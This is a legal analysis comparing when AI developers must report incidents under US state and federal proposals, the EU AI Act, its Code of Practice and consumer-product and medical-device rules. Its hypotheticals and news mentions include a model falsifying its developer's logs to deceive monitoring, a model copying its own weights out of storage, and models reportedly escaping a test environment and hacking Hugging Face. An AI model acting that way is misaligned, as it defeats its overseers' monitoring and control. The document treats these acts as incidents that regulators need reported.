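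This reply is weaker where it assumes that preliminary analysis will be quick. CISA's estimate that it takes hours is for attacks on computer systems, which often leave plain evidence such as a ransom note or a locked server. Davis Wright Tremaine advise developers to make sure they have procedures for distinguishing a technical bug from a critical safety incident. When a model appears to have deceived its developer, making that distinction may take weeks of repeated experiments. The belief trigger allows for this, because the reporting period does not start until the company has enough facts to support a reasonable belief. But a company could then claim for a long time that it was still ruling out a bug, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

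First reports will sometimes be wrong, and federal law is stricter than state law about correcting them. Under CIRCIA, a company must promptly supplement its report when substantial new or different information emerges, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. A developer in New York or Illinois "may" file an amended report, but neither state's reporting section requires it to correct a first report that understated how serious the incident was. Both state laws separately prohibit some misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

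### Facts the company has not learned

The belief trigger still depends on what the company has learned. Nobody read the alert of 3 March for a week, and during that week the developer had arguably learned nothing. If the first engineer had closed the log on 10 March, the facts of 13 March might never have emerged. Under this trigger, a company cannot delay its deadline by postponing a decision, but it may be able to do so by investigating slowly or not at all. Laws that impute knowledge go further and treat a company as knowing what it should have found out.

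Regulating the preliminary analysis, as CISA proposes, would partly solve this problem. The developer knew on 10 March that its model had falsified the logs, and a rule like CISA's would have required it to start checking for a bug as soon as it reasonably could. The rule would not have helped with the unread alert, since it applies only once a company is aware of an incident. Section 1422 has no such requirement, but DFS could try to add one, because the amended Act lets it adopt rules "as needed". DFS could also publish guidance on how much evidence amounts to a reasonable belief when a model has deceived its developer and nobody has been hurt, since companies are most likely to disagree with the regulator in that case.

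## The case for reporting once a causal link is reasonably likely

Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report some injuries before they know whether their systems caused them. Article 73 of the AI Act requires a report once it is reasonably likely that the system led to the harm or, after a death, once the company suspects that it did. The company often already knows about the injury and has to judge whether its system contributed to it. In New York, a company must report once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

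### An immediate duty and an outer limit

Article 73(2), as the European Commission publishes it, requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the serious incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". In any event, the provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident.

In the ambulance case, the provider's support desk learned about the patient from an email on Tuesday, and on Thursday an engineer found that the system had ranked the call as minor after an update that affected slow speakers. That finding probably makes a causal link reasonably likely, so the provider should report on Thursday or very soon after. It cannot use the rest of the 15 days to wait for its lawyers' conclusion the following week, let alone the engineers' proof six weeks later. Even if the engineer had never opened the log,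 the report would have been due within 15 days of Tuesday's email.

Article 73(2) also requires the reporting period to take account of the incident's severity. A provider that took 14 days to report a life-threatening injury could therefore be in breach even though the outer limit had not expired.

Article 73(4) lowers the causal standard when a person has died. The report is due as soon as the provider or the deployer suspects a causal relationship, and at most 10 days after either becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the patient had died before the ambulance service wrote on Tuesday. The support agent wondered that day whether the ranking had played a part. If an agent's suspicion counts as the company's, the provider would have had to report on Tuesday, before the engineer had found anything.

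Article 73(3) sets a two-day limit for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. It does not mention a causal link. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) narrows the second category to infringements that are also serious incidents. It also advises a provider that cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible to send an initial report within the two days.

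The outer limits leave a gap because the definition of a serious incident includes its cause. A provider that knows only what happened to the patient could argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, similarly says that the deadlines start once the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link or sees a reasonable likelihood of one. The ambulance provider's 15 days would then start on Thursday instead of Tuesday, and might never start if the engineer didn't look for a cause.

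The words "in any event" count against this reading. If both limits began when a link became likely, the 15 days would only cap the meaning of "immediately", and a provider that delayed its analysis would face no deadline. But if knowledge of the harm alone were enough, providers would have to report injuries with no apparent connection to their systems. A sensible compromise would start the period when the provider learns of serious harm and has some reason to connect it to its system. The Tuesday email meets that test because a customer sent it to the provider's support desk.

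### Whether a deployer's knowledge counts

The outer limit in Article 73(2) runs from the day "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware" of the incident. Read literally, this could mean that a customer's knowledge starts the provider's 15-day period. If the ambulance service had known about the delayed call since the previous Friday, four of those days would have passed before the provider heard about it. If the ambulance service had said nothing for three weeks, the provider would have missed the deadline before learning of the incident.

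A narrower meaning is more likely. Article 73(5), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also uses "where applicable" when it allows "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" to submit an incomplete first report. There the phrase must refer to a deployer that files the report itself because it cannot reach the provider and has to take over the provider's obligations. Under the Commission's draft, a provider that does not answer within 24 hours counts as unreachable. If "where applicable" has the same meaning in both paragraphs, each party's deadline starts when that party becomes aware of the incident, and the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer has to report.

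The European Commission's draft does not discuss the phrase, and its paraphrases conflict. In its summary, all three deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware, but in its passage on infrastructure, the two-day deadline runs from when the "provider/deployer" became aware.

Article 73(4) is harder to explain away because it omits the words "where applicable" and requires a report as soon as "the provider or the deployer" suspects that the system caused a death. On a literal reading, a dispatcher's suspicion could oblige the provider to report immediately. The provider could not comply unless somebody told it about the suspicion, so a court would probably hold each party responsible only for its own suspicions.

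The question matters more because deployers do not always pass on what they know. Article 26(5) requires a deployer that has identified a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. The provider should therefore learn of the incident within about a day of the deployer identifying it. But a deployer can identify a serious incident only if it realises that the AI system may have been involved, so an ambulance service that blames traffic for the delay has no reason to inform the provider.

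### Indirect causes in the draft guidance

Under the European Commission's draft, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the same harm would not have happened without it, which lawyers call the "but for" test. The draft extends this test to harm that would have been "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred". This seems to mean that the provider must report if the harm would probably not have happened without the malfunction.

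The draft also counts indirect causes. In one of its examples, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, and a doctor then fails to detect a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The incident is still reportable even though the doctor's decision comes between the system's output and the harm. The ambulance case has the same structure, with a dispatcher in place of the doctor.

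The draft limits causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors. If the dispatcher had overruled the system and then sent the ambulance to the wrong address, the provider would have nothing to report. But the provider cannot know this until the ambulance service tells it what the dispatcher did. A provider that wanted to delay reporting could always point to a possible human error. The exclusion would be safer if it applied only once the provider had good evidence of the error.

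The draft also limits reporting of fundamental rights infringements to those that significantly interfere with protected rights "on a large scale". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) concludes that one-off issues need not be reported. The draft's example of indirect causation is a loan refused because of a faulty credit score, but a single refusal would probably not be reportable.

Authorities will also learn of some of the harms discussed in the draft through other reporting laws. Software that analyses medical images is usually a medical device, and Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports on such devices to infringements of fundamental rights. The maker reports injuries to patients under device law instead. The draft treats AI systems that manage water, gas, heating and electricity supplies in much the same way, because their sectors already have reporting laws, so the two-day limit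 for disrupted infrastructure may seldom apply to the systems that run it.

### No final guidance, and a later start

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, and the consultation closed on 7 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73* (2025). No final version appears to exist. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the document as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which postdates the July 2026 amendments to the Act. The bank says the draft addresses when a provider becomes aware of an incident, but on this point the Commission does little more than restate the deadlines.

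The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the reporting rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed most of the high-risk regime, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The main requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

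The amendments did not expressly postpone Article 73. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with listed exceptions that do not include Article 73. The reporting duty formally applies already, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the section that determines which systems are high-risk. Latvijas Banka therefore gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for incident reporting too. The ambulance provider, whose system falls under Annex III, would have no enforceable duty to report until December 2027.

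From then on, a provider that fails to report will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

### The medical device rules behind the wording

Article 73 closely follows Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745). Under Article 87, a device maker must report a serious incident immediately once a causal relationship with its device is established or "reasonably possible", and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If the incident involves a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within 10 days of becoming aware of the incident. For a serious threat to public health, the limit is two days.

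Device makers also have official guidance on what these terms mean in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (MDCG 2023-3, 2023). The Commission chairs the group, which is made up of member-state representatives, and the guidance is not legally binding. The group has revised it twice, and QbD Group's *Second revision to MDCG 2023-3 Guidance document released* describes the January 2025 changes as minor clarifications.

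The guidance defines the "manufacturer awareness date" as the day when the first employee or representative of the maker's organisation receives information about a potentially serious incident. The maker is not allowed to wait until it has investigated. If it has outsourced its complaints handling, the contractor's staff count as part of the organisation. Under this rule, the ambulance provider's awareness date would be Tuesday, even if the support agent told nobody. Because the definition covers "potentially" serious incidents, a company can't argue that it isn't aware of a serious incident until it understands the cause.

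The one exception is when a maker first concludes that an incident is not serious and later receives information that changes its mind. The period then starts when the new information arrives. In one of the group's examples, a maker receives a complaint on 1 June and decides that it does not qualify. New information on 1 July shows that it does, so the report is due by 16 July. If the patient dies on 2 July and the maker learns of it that day, the 10-day limit brings the deadline forward to 12 July. The maker must give both awareness dates in its report and explain the difference between them, which lets a regulator question the first decision.

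The Medical Device Coordination Group considers a causal link reasonably possible if the device "cannot reasonably be excluded as a contributory cause". The maker should weigh medical plausibility, the opinion of healthcare professionals, its own preliminary assessment, its technical documentation, earlier similar incidents and any other relevant evidence it holds. If several devices and drugs are involved, it should assume that its device may have contributed. Article 87(7) of the device regulation requires a maker that is still unsure to report the incident.

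A footnote in the European Commission's draft guidance for AI credits MDCG 2023-3 as the inspiration for the draft's list of serious health harms. But the draft does not adopt MDCG 2023-3's awareness date or its factors for judging a causal link, and the Commission does not explain why.

### How far the device criteria fit AI

"Reasonably possible" in device law became a "reasonable likelihood" in the AI Act, which sounds more demanding, and Article 73 does not require a company in doubt to report. Suppose the ambulance provider's engineers estimate a 30% chance that the update caused the delay. A device maker could not reasonably rule out its product as a cause, so it would have to report. An AI provider could cite the Commission's "more probable" wording and argue that the patient would probably have waited anyway.

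That argument is weak, since a 30% chance that a product put someone in intensive care is a reasonable likelihood in ordinary English. The Commission could settle the matter by adopting the device test in its final guidance. If the patient had died, both laws would use the same standard, suspicion, which the engineers' estimate would easily meet.

Most of the factors for judging a causal link also apply to AI, with some adjustment. Medical plausibility becomes whether the output could have caused the harm through the decision it informed. This is easy to judge for a system with one narrow job, such as ranking emergency calls, because a low ranking can obviously delay an ambulance. Professional opinion is less reliable. A surgeon can often see that an implant has broken, but a dispatcher cannot see why the system ranked a call as minor and may have their own conduct to defend. The dispatcher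 can still say whether the ranking changed what they did, and the provider often has no other way to find out.

A preliminary assessment can be better for an AI system than for a device. An engineer can replay the call through the old and new versions within hours, provided the company has kept the recording and both versions. If it has overwritten any of these, the evidence may be permanently lost. Partly for this reason, Article 73(6) requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes.

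Documentation causes the most trouble, because many AI systems have a known error rate. Suppose the ambulance provider's technical documents state that the system misranks 2% of calls. The provider could then regard a single wrong ranking as normal performance, even if the caller ended up in intensive care. Device law handles side-effects that the maker has documented and quantified in advance through trend reports instead of individual ones. RAPS's *MDCG adds four questions to vigilance terms guidance* describes a similar rule for diagnostic tests, under which the maker must report an error individually unless it can show before the deadline that the error was an "expected erroneous result".

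The AI Act has no such category. The Commission's draft lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents or malfunctions and does not exempt those the provider predicted. Not exempting them is probably the better rule for AI. Reporting under Article 73 depends on whether a particular failure put someone in hospital, and a stated error rate shows only how often the system fails overall.

The two laws also differ on near misses. Device law covers incidents that might have led to death or serious injury in less fortunate circumstances, while the AI Act covers only incidents that led to harm. If the ambulance provider had found the faulty update in a routine test before any caller was harmed, it would have had nothing to report under Article 73. A device maker with the same fault in a product already on the market would probably have had to report it.

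### General-purpose models

A separate rule applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models that people can use for many tasks. Article 55(1)(c) requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers must report "without undue delay", according to the article's text as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the Act sets no number of days. The obligations began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

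The deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help providers show compliance. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's Safety and Security chapter. The code gives signatories two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. The table compares these limits with those in device law and Article 73.

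| Outer limit | Medical devices | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models (Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious public health threat | Widespread infringement; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | None | None | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights |
| 10 days | Death; unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Death | Death |
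| 15 days | Other serious incidents | Other serious incidents | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations |
| Period runs from | First employee or representative receiving information | Awareness of the incident, which the Act does not define | Awareness of the model's involvement |

The five-day rule covers the theft of a model's weights even if the thieves never use the model, but California and New York may require no report until someone is hurt. The rule also applies if the model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

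All the Code's periods start when the provider becomes aware "of the involvement of their model in the incident". Suppose staff at an AI company read in a newspaper on 1 June that a cyberattack has destroyed a water company's control equipment. On 20 June the police tell the AI company that the attackers wrote their code with its model. The report is due on 22 June. If the period had started with awareness of the attack alone, it would have expired on 3 June, before anybody had connected the attack with an AI model. The Code thus makes explicit something like Taylor Wessing's reading of Article 73, in which knowing about the harm is not enough.

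The later start suits these companies. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users reads about deaths and cyberattacks every day and cannot presume that its model played a part in each. The ambulance provider, by contrast, has a limited number of customers and knows what they use its system for, so a complaint about a late ambulance is an obvious reason to check.

It also means that a company could avoid the deadline by never finding out how people use its model. Samwald and colleagues address this in Measure 9.1, which commits signatories to searching for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users and companies that build on the model about any direct channels for reporting incidents. In the water company's case, a signatory that followed the measure might have found a security researcher's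 analysis of the code before the police called.

The Code's wording leaves some cases unclear. Suppose relatives discover that a user who died by suicide had discussed suicide at length with a chatbot, and they send the transcript to the developer. The developer learns that day that its model was involved, but it may need much longer to judge whether the conversation contributed to the death. The Code requires a report if the developer suspects a causal relationship "with reasonable likelihood", and the 10 days run from when it learns of the involvement. If it reaches that level of suspicion only on day 12, the deadline has already passed. The best way to comply is to assess the link within the 10 days and report if it remains a serious possibility.

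It is also unclear whether a provider counts as aware when it only suspects that its model was involved, for instance because the attackers' code resembles the model's style. If it does not, the Code requires a report but never starts the period for sending it. A suspicion that is reasonably likely to be correct should therefore start the period too. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered, and notes that this gives providers some leeway.

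A company can fall under both regimes if it builds a high-risk system on its own model. The European Parliament and Council made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most such systems in July 2026. The same office could then oversee two reports about one event whose deadlines started on different days.

### Acting before anyone has proof

The main reason to accept a likely link is that proof takes a long time. The ambulance provider needed about seven weeks after the first complaint to show that the update had caused the delay. Unless it withdrew the update first, people who speak slowly would have waited longer for ambulances in every city that used the system. Article 73(8) requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, so if the provider reported on Thursday, the authority would have to act by the following Thursday. Latham & Watkins note that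 the authority's options include a recall or a ban on further sales.

Authorities can also find links that no single company can see. The European Commission's first stated aim for the duty is an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. Suppose two providers license the same speech-recognition component, and each hears of one delayed call from a slow speaker. Each delay has another plausible explanation, such as traffic. An authority with both reports has a good reason to examine the component, but it will never receive them if each company waits to prove the cause.

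The injured person usually cannot report the incident. A patient in intensive care is unlikely to know that software ranked the emergency call, and the family will blame the ambulance service. If the law let the provider wait for proof before reporting, the people with the most reason to complain would not know that its software might be responsible.

The EU standard has an advantage over reasonable belief because it sets an outer limit on the time to report. In New York and Illinois, a developer that never gathers enough facts to support a belief never faces a deadline. In the EU, a provider that receives a serious complaint has at most 15 days to report, however slowly its engineers work. This holds only if the 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of the harm. On Taylor Wessing's reading they do not, so the EU rule would have the same weakness as the American ones.

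### When the cause is obscure

Companies doubt the standard's assumption that a provider can tell when a causal link is likely. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the Act's undefined terms, which companies find confusing when they design reporting procedures. The "but for" test makes the judgment harder because the provider must work out what would have happened without the malfunction. When an AI system advises a doctor, for example, the provider must guess what the doctor would have decided alone.

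Device makers have faced the same difficulty for years. A patient with an implant may also be taking several drugs and have an underlying disease, and the maker often cannot separate their effects from the implant's. Under the guidance for devices, a maker in doubt should report the incident. If its completed analysis shows that the incident did not qualify, it can file a final report marked "non-reportable". False alarms still take up officials' time, but the company does not have to stand by a suspicion that proved wrong. The Commission could offer AI providers the same option.

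Providers may also fear that a report will be treated as an admission of wrongdoing. For general-purpose models, Samwald and colleagues state that reporting a serious incident is not such an admission. Article 73 has no similar statement for high-risk systems, and a provider that reports a "reasonable likelihood" that its system injured someone may expect the victim's lawyers to ask for the report. The final guidance could include the same statement, but a court could still consider the facts in the report.

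These answers work for a single injury that follows a single output, but they help much less when the harm appears only in statistics. Another of the Commission's examples is a recruitment system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. No individual rejection reveals this, since every employer turns down good applicants. The provider has to compare how the system treats different groups.

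Suppose the system shortlists 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally qualified women. If it treated the two groups alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same shortlisting rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap. Somewhere between these sample sizes, a link between the system and the lower rate for women becomes reasonably likely, but neither the Act nor the draft specifies where. A cautious provider could therefore defend reporting at 200 applicants, and a reluctant one could defend waiting until 2,000.

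The 15-day outer limit does not solve this problem, because the provider may not be aware of any harm. Rejected candidates do not know how the system treated other people, and the employer may never record their gender or ethnicity. Unless somebody compares how the system treated different groups, neither the immediate duty to report nor the 15-day period begins.

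## The case for imputing knowledge and requiring companies to look

Under all the triggers discussed so far, a company can avoid a deadline by not looking for incidents. Supporters of imputed knowledge would treat the company as knowing what a careful company in its place would have found out.

Suppose two developers run the same monitoring program, and it flags the same kind of falsified logs at both. The first developer reads its alerts daily and investigates this one. The second has assigned nobody to read them and never learns of the incident. Under a discovery trigger, only the first has a deadline to report, even though the second is ignorant because of its own staffing decision. Imputing knowledge would give both a deadline and remove a financial reason for not looking.

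US law has imputed knowledge in this way to makers and sellers of consumer products since 1978. The US rules for medical devices are narrower and depend on what individual employees know.

### The consumer product rules

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates products such as toys, power tools and household appliances. A company that makes, imports or sells one must tell the Commission immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This part of the rule is close to New York's reasonable-belief trigger.

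The Commission's rules go further and specify what information a company has (CPSC, 2019). Under section 1115.11, information counts as the company's once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. The Commission also treats the company as knowing what a reasonable person in its circumstances would know, including anything it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. The wording was the same in May 2025, according to CPSC's *Imputed knowledge*.

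These rules are the Commission's interpretation of the Consumer Product Safety Act, so a court could disagree with them. But the Act's penalty provisions support the Commission, because their definition of "knowing", reproduced in CPSC (2013), includes knowledge that a reasonable person would have had after taking due care.

Section 1115.14 sets a timetable, which excludes weekends and holidays:

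- Information should take at most 5 days to get from the employee who received it to the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting.
- An investigation should take at most 10 days, unless the company can show that it reasonably needed longer.
- The company then has 24 hours to report.

The section does not specify whether the 10 days start when the employee receives the information or when it reaches management. If the periods run one after another, the company has 16 working days, or a little over three weeks. It often has less, because the 24 hours begin as soon as the company has enough information, even if it is still investigating.

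At the end of the 10 days, the Commission treats the company as having considered everything that a diligent investigation would have found. In the case of the falsified logs, if the engineer who read the alert on 10 March had closed the log and told nobody, New York's 72 hours might never have started. Under the consumer product timetable, if 10 March was a Tuesday, the information should have reached management by 17 March and the investigation should have ended by 31 March. A diligent investigation would have found the same falsification in four other jobs, so the developer would have had to report by 1 April at the latest.

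The rules are stricter about deaths and grievous injuries. If a company has information that a defect in its product may have contributed to one, it must report unless it has investigated and determined that the information is not reportable, so a company that does nothing breaks the rule. The company may deny in its report that the product is defective. It must later give the Commission a chronology that begins with the first information that led to the report, so that officials can check how long each step took.

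### The medical device rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a device manufacturer to report deaths and serious injuries that its product may have contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Under section 803.3 of FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2024), a manufacturer becomes aware of a reportable event when any of its employees does. The employee needs only information that "reasonably suggests" that such an event has occurred. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report, according to FDA's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*

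A shorter limit of five working days applies when the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Here FDA counts only the knowledge of employees who manage regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or whose jobs involve collecting or reporting adverse events. This is sensible, because a salesperson can recognise an injury but often cannot judge whether the public is at risk. FDA also says these employees may become aware of the need to act through trend analysis, so a pattern in the data can start the five days even if no single case stands out.

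FDA's definition attributes an employee's knowledge to the company but does not cover facts that no employee knew, so it is less demanding than the CPSC's rule about companies that fail to look. It can be more demanding when an employee has read the information, because that employee need not be someone who could be expected to appreciate its significance.

MD+DI, a trade publication for the device industry, reports that manufacturers often miss deadlines because they do not realise that any employee's awareness starts the reporting period. Under a separate rule, health facilities become aware of an event when their medical personnel obtain information about it. ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care* nevertheless offers facilities two later starting points: when the reporting manager receives an internal report, or when an investigation shows that the device played a role. Neither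 fits FDA's text well if a nurse already had the information, because the definition of medical personnel includes anyone licensed to administer health care.

### Unread alerts, queued complaints and chat messages

Neither agency's rules apply to AI incidents in general, though FDA's cover AI software that is a medical device. Applied by analogy, the rules would probably lead to the following results in three common situations at AI companies.

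| Situation | Medical device rule | Consumer product rule |
|---|---|---|
| An automated monitor flags a transcript and nobody reads it | Not aware | Aware once a careful company would have read it |
| A user's complaint sits unopened in a queue | Unclear | Aware once a careful company would have checked it |
| A researcher posts convincing evidence in a chat channel | Aware that day | Aware, with up to five working days for the evidence to reach management |

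Under the consumer product rule, the effect of the unread alert depends on how soon a careful developer would have read it. The monitor flagged the falsified logs on 3 March. If a careful developer would have read the alert by the next day, the Commission's approach would impute knowledge from 4 March instead of 10 March, and the last day to report would move from 1 April to 26 March. If the alert was one of thousands that looked equally trivial, a careful developer might not have read it at all.

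Both agencies wrote their rules on the assumption that people would review the information. Suppose the developer uses a second AI model to review flagged transcripts, and on 3 March this model writes a one-line summary concluding that the first model deceived its monitoring. No employee has the information yet, so under FDA's definition the developer would still not be aware. That result is hard to defend, because the analysis is complete and somebody only has to read it. The consumer product rule works better here, since due care would include reading what the company's own reviewer concluded. A new law could address such cases directly by giving companies a fixed time, such as two days, to read any alert above a certain severity.

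Complaints are easier to decide under the consumer product rule, which mentions them explicitly. If the ambulance service's email about the patient in intensive care had sat unopened for two weeks, whether the provider knew enough to report would depend, under the Commission's approach, on what it would have learned by opening the email and checking. FDA's wording is less clear. Its 30 days start when a manufacturer receives "or otherwise" becomes aware of the information. The provider has arguably received an unopened email, but FDA's definition of awareness requires an employee to have acquired the information.

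The chat message counts under both rules because a researcher is an employee and can appreciate what the evidence means. Under FDA's rule, it counts even though no manager read the channel. But a message that a transcript "looks odd" would not reasonably suggest a reportable event, whereas one that lists five falsified logs and explains why a bug is unlikely probably would. Similarly, according to FDA's *Summary MDR Reporting Requirements*, an outside health professional's statement does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to report, because the event must still meet the legal criteria.

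### European duties to monitor

If a company fails to look, imputed knowledge penalises it only when there was an incident to find. A separate duty to look can apply before anybody has been hurt, and an authority can enforce it by inspecting the company's monitoring.

Article 72 of the AI Act imposes a duty to look on providers of high-risk systems. They must set up a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks, and follow a written plan. They must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the product's performance throughout its lifetime, which can come from deployers or other sources. The duty extends well beyond looking for incidents, because its purpose is to let providers check that the product still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight.

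In the ambulance case, a provider that never analysed its logs of low-urgency rankings would probably breach Article 72. But that breach would not start the 15-day period in Article 73, which runs from awareness. A court could interpret awareness to include what proper monitoring would have shown, although nothing in the text requires this. Under the consumer product rules, by contrast, poor monitoring can itself make a report late.

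Article 72 would also help with the recruitment system. A provider would struggle to defend a monitoring plan with no comparison of how the system treats different groups, since discrimination is one of the best-known risks of such software. But the article does not list the measurements a provider must make, and an employer that never recorded applicants' gender or ethnicity could not supply the data.

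Article 26(5) requires deployers to do their own monitoring, following the provider's instructions for use, and to pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform both the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. This duty to suspend and inform applies earlier than their duty to give notice of a serious incident, because it does not require anyone to have been harmed. An ambulance service that noticed several low rankings it could not explain might have to act before any patient suffered.

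The weakness of this arrangement is that the provider writes the instructions. If the provider does not tell dispatchers to check a sample of rankings, the ambulance service has less to monitor and the provider hears about fewer problems. An authority would notice this only by examining the instructions together with the provider's monitoring plan. Like the reporting duty, these articles will have little practical effect on the ambulance system until December 2027.

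### Proposals in California

California has no comparable duty, because each large developer decides in its own published framework how thoroughly to look for incidents. OpenAI asked the state to go further in August 2026, a month after two of the company's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

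OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defines these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition is broader than SB 53's in one respect, because it counts such conduct even if nobody is injured. But it covers only threats to outsiders, so a developer would not have to look for a model that falsified the developer's own logs or sabotaged its research.

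The request as reported also would not change SB 53's trigger. A developer that monitored its models would discover more incidents, so the existing trigger would work better. If the developer failed to monitor, it would break the new duty, but the 15-day reporting period would still not begin.

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it prepared with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's recommendations. They include expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, setting baseline safety standards, and allowing the state to order a company to shut down a dangerous model. The governor's list does not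 specify which incidents the expanded duty would add or what knowledge would trigger it.

Independent verification could provide some of that knowledge. If an outside tester found that a model had evaded monitoring and sent the company its results, the company could hardly deny having discovered the behaviour. The consumer product rules already list information from independent laboratories as something a company should study when deciding whether to report. Two laws Newsom had recently signed, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on a state registry of AI auditors, would help organise such testing.

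Safety groups have asked for outside checks partly because they do not trust companies to disclose what they find. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to US senators to demand mandatory, independent audits, complaining that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models" (ARI, 2026).

### Proposals in Congress

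The federal AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in 2026, would start the reporting deadline at discovery, as California does. Developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, about half the time California allows, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and consult developers on the reporting thresholds. A company that did not look for dangerous activity, and so discovered none, would still have nothing to report.

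The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 has a 72-hour reporting limit, down from 15 days in an earlier proposal, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum. Developers would report to an Under Secretary in the Commerce Department. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Three of the Act's four definitions of a critical safety incident do not require any harm. A company can easily overlook an incident that has hurt nobody, so how well these definitions work depends heavily on whether companies monitor their models.

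Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stronger ones have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three on testing, licensing and liability, but not on when an incident becomes reportable. Their testing provisions would still affect what the government knows. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations. An evaluator who saw the falsified logs could alert the government even if the developer had not read them. The company's own knowledge would then matter less, though evaluators who test a model before deployment may miss what it does later.

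Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make blocking a dangerous release harder than it is today. That criticism concerns the government's power to act on what it knows, not when a company must report.

### Cost, competition and too much data

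Companies object that looking for incidents is expensive. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and required substantial computing power (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*). However, those costs were for a wide range of safeguards. Requiring companies to read the alerts they already generate would cost much less than requiring them to build new monitoring systems.

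Smaller companies may find the expense harder to bear. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said OpenAI's competitors might not have the systems or resources to absorb it. The article also raises the possibility that the request would help OpenAI keep its lead. That motive would be a reason to look closely at who would have to comply, though it would not make the proposal wrong.

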